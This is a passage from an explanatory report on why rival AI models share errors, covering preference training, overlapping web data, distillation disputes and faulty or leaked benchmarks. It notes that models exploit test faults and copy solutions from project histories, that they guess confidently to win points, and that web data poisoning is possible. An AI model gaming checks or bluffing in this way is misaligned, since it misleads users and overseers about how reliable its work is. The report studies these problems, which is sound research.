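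With copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the error correlation was 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. A majority of nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. Markets with 40 copies did no better. The correlation was 0.59 when the same model answered in separate runs, so some of the 0.70 could come from copies influencing each other through the market price rather than from a common cause.

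To find the source of the correlation, Begin and colleagues compared model versions from successive stages of training. The table shows the error correlation between copies of each version, with the version's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 (64.4%) | 0.80 (66.7%) | 0.83 (63.5%) |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 (67.9%) | 0.75 (78.1%) | Not tested |
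| Princeton's versions of Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.18 (54.3%) | 0.64 (58.8%) | Not tested |

DPO raised the correlation sharply in all three cases. The Tülu results are more informative, because Princeton's model was close to guessing before DPO and the resulting noise may have kept its correlation low. RLVR added only 0.03, which is within the margin of error. But the correlation was already 0.80 by then, so the result doesn't show that RLVR would have little effect on a model not trained with DPO.

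All the figures in the table are correlations between copies of the same model, so they measure how consistently a model repeats its own mistakes. Suppose a model leans towards the right answer on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the wrong one on 30%, and gives the answer it leans towards 80% of the time. The errors of two copies of the model then have a correlation of 0.32. If training raises that 80% to 95%, the correlation rises to 0.78 and accuracy rises from 62% to 68%, although the model still leans the same way on every question. DPO may have had a similar effect on Tülu 3.

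The effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, supports this reading. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 without changing the model's weights, the correlation between copies of Llama fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 69.3%.

Greater consistency makes two rival models' errors more correlated if the models tend to lean toward wrong answers on the same questions. In this example, the correlation between their errors rises from 0.16 to 0.39 if the correlation between their leanings is 0.5, but stays at zero if their leanings are unrelated, however consistent each model becomes. Preference training could therefore raise this correlation by amplifying wrong leanings that both models already had from pretraining. Begin and colleagues also suspect that pretraining creates the shared knowledge and that later stages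 amplify its effect on answers.

They did test four models from different developers (Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4) and found a correlation of 0.40 between them, compared with 0.68 between copies. But all four had already been through post-training, and we can't say whether preference training raised the correlation without the same figure for earlier versions. Bone and colleagues' hiring experiment included earlier versions, but for most of the models it did not separate preference training from the other stages.

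TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong, and models have probably read the same misconceptions in pretraining, so its correlations may be higher than those for ordinary questions. Begin and colleagues also tested only DPO, not reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and only models with at most 70 billion parameters.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Researchers have compared different developers' models more directly on requests with no single right answer. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared models' reviews of 742 books with reviews from the website Goodreads. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sentiment of a book's reviews covered the full range for people but was mostly above 0.85 for Llama-2-chat. Wu and colleagues found similar narrowing in several models and suspected that preference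 training caused it. The narrowing was partly an advantage in programming, where the models' solutions used fewer different algorithms than people's did but were more often correct and efficient.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers per model to each request. Similarity was measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and GPT-4o, from the American developer OpenAI, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest shared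 data pipelines and training on other models' output as possible causes.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are far too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever wrote them. They therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they grouped answers by idea. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported therefore comes from answering the same request, and the least similar models in Jiang and colleagues' study scored no higher than answers with different ideas typically do.

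Some of the effect remains, because 61% of the pairs in the original study had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas (20% to 32%). But the 61% comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of how often a model repeats itself, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether rival developers' models resemble one another.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The answers about time were among the least varied for the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to the worst case.

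It is also unknown how varied people's answers would be. Comparing time to a river is an ancient idea, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Neither study tested models before and after preference training, so even a real resemblance between rival models could come from pretraining text instead.

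### Similar style and shared error

Similarity of style is a poor guide to the error correlation, ρ. Two models that both favour a river metaphor could miss entirely different questions in a chemistry exam. Similarity of length is also a poor guide, unless a preference for long or short answers makes a reward model favour wrong ones.

A shared tendency to sound confident is more harmful, even if it doesn't change each model's errors. A user who compares two models' answers might notice that one is hesitant and check further. If both developers have trained the hesitation away, the user loses that warning.

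Sycophancy changes models' answers, making the user's guess a common cause of error. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 1%. If a user mentions a mistaken guess and each model independently goes along with it 40% of the time, both will repeat it 16% of the time. In those cases, the user sees the guess confirmed twice.

The leaderboard questions used to measure shared error are exam questions, which don't normally include a user's guess. Two models could therefore have a low error correlation on a leaderboard and still make the same mistakes when a user mentions a guess. The user can avoid much of this problem by asking both models without mentioning the guess.

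## Public datasets and text written by other models

Leaving out the guess doesn't help with mistakes that both models learned from the same text. Spiro suggested overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architecture as possible causes of the correlated forecasts, but did not separate their effects. Developers' training text overlaps because they collect many of the same web pages and train on text that other companies' models wrote.

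### From web pages to a training set

Developers crawl the web, filter the pages, remove duplicates and mix the result with other sources. This process is easiest to see in open datasets. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the main text of each page, discarded pages that weren't in English or seemed low-quality, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 15 trillion tokens. A developer who uses such a dataset still has to decide how much code, science and other text to add.

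Developers who crawl different sites can still end up with similar text if they filter for the same things. To make a smaller version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value. They then trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to discard more than 90% of the text. For another open dataset, DataComp-LM (2024), Li and colleagues used a classifier to select roughly the top tenth of pages. The classifier's examples of good text came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from a collection written mostly by GPT-4. Both filters favour pages that explain things clearly, and both depend partly on a language model's output, so one company's model can influence which text another company uses for pretraining, even if it wrote none of that text.

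A filter like this can change which answer is more common in the data. Imagine that 200 forum posts give the right dose of a garden chemical and 100 polished articles give a wrong one. If the filter keeps 10% of the posts and 60% of the articles, 20 pages with the right dose and 60 with the wrong one remain. Two developers with similar filters would both end up with data that mostly gives the wrong dose.

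Removing duplicates can reduce hundreds of word-for-word copies of a false claim to one, but it does little when each site rewrites the claim. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from FineWeb only within each dated version of the crawl, because removing them across all versions did not give better models. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear in the dataset many times.

### What outsiders can infer about closed models

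Anyone can look up a page in the training data of a fully open model such as AllenAI's Olmo. For closed models, the evidence about training data is indirect, apart from the mentions of Common Crawl in OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries. Google and OpenAI announced agreements in 2024 to use Reddit's posts. Reddit later sued Anthropic, alleging that it scraped more than 100,000 posts and comments to train Claude, according to Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’*. If the allegation is true, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all trained models on Reddit posts.

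A large overlap is therefore very likely, but outsiders don't know whether the companies' filters are alike or how heavily each company weights the shared sources.

### How the same text leads to the same error

Two developers can pick up the same false claim from different pages. If 300 pages make the claim and 100 correct it, developers who split the 400 pages at random would each get about 150 pages that make the claim and 50 that correct it. Bommasani and colleagues saw the same effect with large separate samples.

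Overlapping pages and filters should contribute most to shared errors on obscure questions. Suppose only one page mentions a minor battle, and it gives the wrong year. If two developers each independently keep a random half of all pages, both will keep that page 25% of the time. If they use identical filters that keep half of all pages, both will keep it 50% of the time.

Shared errors are easy to find in code but harder to explain. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs that nine models wrote in C. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Ghanem attributes the mistakes to insecure public code in the training data. But such mistakes are easy to make in C, so models trained on separate collections of code might make them too. Attackers could also exploit shared pages. Ghanem cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing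 that planting harmful text in web-scale datasets is practical at modest cost, and a single planted page could reach every developer that collects it.

Models can also make the same errors because some facts rarely appear on the web. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a well-trained base model should make some errors even if its training text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the expected error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A birthday that appears on one web page will be rare in every developer's crawl, so different models will tend to get the same people's birthdays wrong.

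However, they probably won't give the same wrong birthdays, because two models that each guess a date at random would match only about once in 365 attempts. A user who compares the answers will usually notice the difference, as with separately invented headache figures. When models repeat a false claim that appears on many pages, their answers agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Even a gap in public data can lead models to give the same answers to yes-or-no questions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 items about the features of 300 writing systems. On 172 items (5.7%), all four models gave the same answer, which differed from the reference data. If the models' errors were independent and equally frequent, each model would have to be wrong on about 49% of the items to produce that many, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Coincidence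 is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some items may be hard, and some reference answers may be wrong.

A broader search for shared gaps found little. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, reasoned that questions requiring the same knowledge should be answered right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After a correction for guessing, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali linked to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. The method relies on differences between models, however, so it would not detect a gap that all 24 share.

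To find out how much shared text matters, researchers would have to vary the pretraining data and count how often the models' errors coincide. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for language models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) comes closest. It found that similar algorithms made similar errors on the same data, and that a base model's errors carried over to the versions fine-tuned from it, but it did not vary the base models' pretraining data.

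A small experiment with existing models could check whether two models that share a dataset also share more errors than two that don't. For *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose training data, Magnusson and colleagues pretrained models of up to a billion weights on 25 different datasets, with several random starting points, and published the models.

### Public instruction and preference datasets

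Developers also share much smaller datasets that they use after pretraining. In 2022, Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 comparisons in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Anthropic had collected them to train its own early assistants, and in 2023 Meta used them, along with a much larger set of its own, to train Llama 2's reward models. Both companies have replaced those models several times since.

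GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by a variety of models. Hugging Face and AllenAI used it to train Zephyr and Tülu 2 with DPO. For Tülu 3, AllenAI built new preference data in a similar way, with GPT-4o as the rater. It published the data and reused the recipe for its OLMo 2 models. If OpenAI's models tend to rate a certain kind of wrong answer too highly, the Zephyr, Tülu and OLMo 2 models could all have learned to produce it.

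Nearly all the documented users of these public datasets are open developers. Large closed developers can afford their own ratings, and it is unknown whether any of them has trained a current flagship model on the public sets.

### Why a student repeats its teacher's errors

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model, which is usually more capable. The training makes each token the teacher wrote more likely, whether or not the answer is true. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would give every answer as often as its teacher does, so if the teacher gives a wrong year 70% of the time, the student would too. Developers can run code or check a sum before they train on it, but they can't check most factual claims as easily.

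In this invented example, a teacher model is wrong on 10% of questions and two rival students are each wrong on 30%, all independently. Distillation then makes each student give the teacher's answer on a random 80% of questions and leaves its other answers unchanged.

| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Each student's error rate | 30% | 14% |
| Chance that a student is wrong when the teacher is wrong | 30% | 86% |
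| Chance that one student is wrong when the other is wrong | 30% | 55% |

Both student models become much more accurate but much less useful as checks on the teacher or each other. Each student shares errors with the teacher because it copied the teacher, and the students share errors with each other because they copied the same one.

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through text unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the numbers named owls as its favourite animal more often, but the effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model. Rival developers usually pretrain their own base models, so a student trained on a rival's model is more likely to inherit errors found in the teacher's answers than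 traits passed on through unrelated text.

### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

Most leading closed developers forbid rivals to train on their models' answers (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, it accused more companies and reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

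| Developer | Exchanges with Claude alleged in February | Exchanges with Claude alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
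| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |

Anthropic says that Zhipu collected Claude's answers and also used Claude to judge answers from Zhipu's models and to score and filter their training data. Claude's blind spots could spread to those models this way too, since a wrong answer that Claude fails to catch stays in the data.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as coming from their own models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests to Moonshot in ten days. A customer who used Claude to check one of those answers would have been comparing two answers from Claude.

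On September 8, three US security agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, according to Caixin Global (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026). If the accusations are right, several Chinese models were trained on output from the same US models, so checking one against another is less likely to catch errors than it seems.

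China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions for AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

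Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restricting their access to chips, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence when the White House made its claim about K3 in July. Some indirect evidence came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers (The Insider, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*). This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but Moonshot could have collected some of that text from the public web.

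There is better evidence for the more general claim that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that these documents show companies and universities using American models to build training data for Qwen and other systems. Many of these projects involve small specialised models, so they are weaker evidence about flagship models.

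None of these accusations includes a measurement of whether the accused companies' models make the same mistakes as Claude. If they do, the overlap should be largest in coding and using software tools, which Anthropic says the campaigns targeted. The models may differ more from Claude in what they refuse to do, because Anthropic expects that Claude's safeguards won't carry over.

### Chatbot text from the web and from contract workers

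Developers can also train on a rival's answers without meaning to. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and estimated in 2025 that about half of newly published articles were mainly machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and quality filters may remove many of these articles. The rest can spread one popular chatbot's errors to every company that trains on newly crawled text. Common Crawl data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains far less machine-written text.

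Contract workers can also submit chatbot text, which a developer may then pay for as human work. In a 2023 study of crowd workers, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% used a language model to summarize texts when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The summaries written with a model's help were good but more alike.

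That rate is old and came from a general crowd platform, so it may not apply to the experts whom contractors such as Mercor hire. Those experts earn more and face more checks, but they also have much better chatbots to copy from. Schaeffer and colleagues' discarded trial suggests that the problem persists on at least some platforms in 2026.

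## Benchmarks as common targets

AI developers that shared no contractors or data would still test their models on many of the same benchmarks. Developers use the scores to decide what to build and release, so a benchmark that rewards a mistake can encourage that mistake at several companies.

### Choosing a model by its score

Developers use benchmark scores as early as the choice of training data. Penedo and colleagues, for example, chose FineWeb's filters by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing the models' benchmark scores. Developers can also design training environments to resemble benchmark tasks, since both combine a task with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work at a computer's command line. Its creators, quoted in Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, report that several AI developers and data vendors ranked its tasks among the best environments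 they had seen.

Scores can also affect which version of a model a company releases. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers typically finish with several versions, each better at different tasks, and may choose one because it has a clear lead on a popular leaderboard.

Suppose two developers each have ten candidate versions of a model. Five have a habit that adds two points to a benchmark score, and other differences move the scores up or down with a standard deviation of two points. A developer who releases the top scorer will pick a version with the habit about 86% of the time. Both released models will then have it 74% of the time, compared with 25% if each developer had picked at random. The developers don't need to share any data for this to happen, and they may not know the habit exists.

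Many of these habits are good, such as checking a calculation. A benchmark encourages shared errors when it rewards behaviour users would not want. This can happen when its scoring rule favours guessing, its questions have leaked into training data, or its tests or answer key are faulty.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argues that ordinary scoring rules encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. If that chance is 5%, for example, the expected score is 0.05 points for answering and zero for "I don't know".

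A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs c points, then

expected score from answering = p − c × (1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). For answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must be t / (1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2 by mistake) and 9 points for 90%.

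If two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly, the one that always answers gets 76 right and 24 wrong on average. The other gets 70 right and says it doesn't know the rest.

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Score of the model that always answers | Score of the model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 70 |
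| 0.25 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 52 | 70 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 |

A developer who chooses between them by the ordinary score will release the model that makes 24 errors instead of the one that makes none. Its rivals have the same incentive if they aim at tests scored the same way, as most popular tests are. Of the ten that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still have rated such an answer below a fair one that contained made-up information. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or missing one, according to the instructions in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

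Developers may also build this incentive into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the checking program gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, the model learns to guess.

The scoring rule doesn't determine which questions a model gets wrong. If the two developers both release the model that always answers, and the 30 questions each model doesn't know are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 5.8% of all questions and their error correlation, ρ, will be zero. If the 30 questions are the same for both models, both will be wrong on 19.2% and ρ will be 0.74, even if the models guess independently. If both had answered "I don't know" to those questions, neither would have made an error. The rule therefore causes the most shared errors where rival models already have the same gaps in their knowledge, such as the birthdays that appear on only one web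 page.

As with the birthdays, users can often catch these errors by comparing answers. When asked for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. Guesses are more likely to match when there are few plausible answers. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and Meta's and Anthropic's models made similar mistakes.

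The paper's mathematics shows what a test-taker should do to get a high score, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Preference training could produce much of the same behaviour, since Fein and colleagues' reward models also favoured confident answers. The paper acknowledges that post-training has reduced some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

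"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of the main benchmarks, as some national exams in India do. Adding a separate test for invented answers would not be enough, because a model that answered "I don't know" would still lose points on all the other tests. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can do well on both kinds of test, because when it is unsure it can guess on tests without a penalty and decline to answer on the rest.

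### Questions that leak into training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a problem and the project's code from before programmers fixed it. The model writes its own fix, which must pass tests that it can't see. Because the projects are public, developers who train models on open-source code may also collect the original fixes.

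OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks, with up to 15 turns for each task. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini gave the corrected line of code from another project after seeing only the task's ID.

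This is strong evidence that three rival companies trained on some of the same test material. It doesn't show how much, because OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks each model remembered. GPT-5 also had access to the answers and could have given hints, although a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for hints.

Models trained on leaked questions mostly learn the same correct answers, which can distort measurements of shared error. Suppose two models err independently on 30% of new questions, and both have memorised the correct answers to the same half of a benchmark. On the whole benchmark, each errs on 15% of questions and both err on 4.5%, which gives an error correlation (ρ) of 0.18 although their errors on new questions are unrelated. Users who relied on the models' 85% scores would expect half as many errors on new work as they would get.

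A leak can create a real shared error if the published answer is wrong. Two models that memorise it will give the same wrong answer, and the benchmark will count both as correct.

### How many tests are faulty

In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks found faults in a large share of their problems.

| Benchmark | Problems | Faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | At least 82 of the 138 that OpenAI audited |
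| SWE-Bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 200 according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 according to software engineers |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12 |

OpenAI audited those 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks because its o3 model did not solve them reliably, so the fault rate of at least 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone are 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task's tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Three engineers had reviewed every task in 2024 to remove such faults.

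OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks also had overly strict tests or vague descriptions. Others had misleading descriptions or tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The reviewers looked closely only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed other flawed tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent check of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

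Faults in FrontierMath were harder to find because few people can solve the problems. After experts reviewed a random sample a second time, Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of problems had an error. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version in June addressed errors in 42%. This suggests that a careful human check can miss most of a benchmark's faults.

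### Whether models learn a test's faults

A wrong entry in an answer key doesn't necessarily make models worse. If a mathematician makes an unusual slip in one solution, candidate models are unlikely to repeat it, so they all lose the point. This makes the score less accurate without favouring any kind of model.

The FrontierMath correction fits this explanation. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports Epoch's finding that all scores rose while the ranking stayed similar. If the models had learned the wrong answers in the key, correcting it would have lowered their scores. It also reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems rose from about 35% to 72.5%. Epoch corrected or removed only 19 of the 50 hardest problems, so these changes would explain the jump only if the model had solved almost all the corrected ones. Different test settings may have contributed.

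The evidence is also limited to a benchmark whose answers most developers could not see. OpenAI was an exception. It commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

Programming tests are more likely to teach bad habits, because their faults can favour one way of working. Tests that are too loose give full credit for incomplete fixes, while tests that are too strict favour a model that recognises the original project and adds what its programmers added, whether or not the description asks for it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had probably appeared in a later version of the software, and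 predicted that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

Models must have passed faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro too. The best pass rate was 80.3%, but only 73% of the tasks were sound by the AI agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. At least 8% to 14% of the tasks were therefore both faulty and passed. Loose tests could explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only 4% of all tasks by the agents' count and 9% by the engineers'. That leaves about 4% to 5% of tasks that a model passed despite an overly strict test or a vague or misleading description. The model may have guessed, remembered or found what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

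So models can gain points from a test's faults, and two developers who select models by their scores on the same test may both end up with models that exploit those faults. But none of these audits involved training a model to score well on a faulty test and then checking its work elsewhere, so it is still an inference that benchmark faults spread into ordinary use. This spread is more plausible for training environments, where the faulty score directly changes the model's weights, than for a benchmark that a developer uses only to choose between versions.

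### A leaderboard based on users' votes

Chatbot Arena scores models using visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates the scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models.

Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI developer Cohere and had submitted models themselves, analysed data from about two million of these comparisons and found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 such versions on the site in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

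The highest of several uncertain scores will usually be too high. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, although another passage of the paper gives about 50 points for 20 versions.

LMArena, the site's operator, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows and that its policy has been public since March 2024. It attributes the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. It also objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates that a company that tests 50 versions gains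 about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

LMArena is right about the noise, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise. Its point about new votes is stronger, since they can correct an inflated score. But they can't change which version the company released, and that matters more for shared errors than the score does. If several companies release the versions that Arena voters like best, the voters' tastes become a common cause of those models' errors. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps companies find their best models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and keep the winner.

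The winner may not be the most accurate version, depending on how people vote. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that contained a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells ratings by paid experts, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers judge badly. It also claims that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and that this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

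Training on Arena data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different proportions of it and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Comparisons won on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

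The data made the model much better at the kind of request Arena users send, but its exam accuracy fell slightly. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live site. The experiment also didn't test whether the model made more errors in its answers to Arena users.

Rival developers can collect the same prompts from the site because it sends each one to two models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Prompts also recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025. They are not typical of what people need from a chatbot. For example, one published sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

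### Benchmarks made by firms that sell training data

Some human-data contractors also publish benchmarks. Scale AI created SWE-Bench Pro and helped create Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests that give no credit for "I don't know". *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists Scale among the evaluators that keep some or all of their testing process private. Mercor publishes the APEX series and keeps some of the series' prompts secret.

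Secrecy protects a test from leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. If a contractor uses the same experts for training data and tests, and those experts share a misconception, a model that learned it from their data will get credit for repeating it on the test. A competitor's model that answers correctly will lose a point, and its developer might respond by buying the same data. This risk is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that Scale's or Mercor's benchmarks have had this effect.

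Popular benchmarks also concentrate on a few kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had even one task with at least five benchmark prompts. The benchmarks covered lawyers' tasks well, for instance, but barely covered those of legal secretaries. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The figure is provisional, since Mercor left out benchmarks that current models already do well on, and the company could profit from demand for new tests. But if popular benchmarks do neglect most occupations, a mistake that several models learned from the same web pages could easily persist in that work, because no developer would lose points for it.

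### New benchmarks and private tests

Developers may not target any one benchmark long enough to make their models much more alike. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, and withdrew its support for the replacement less than five months later. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* argues that AI can speed up the development of new tests, and that models reaching the top of old ones is less alarming than it seems.

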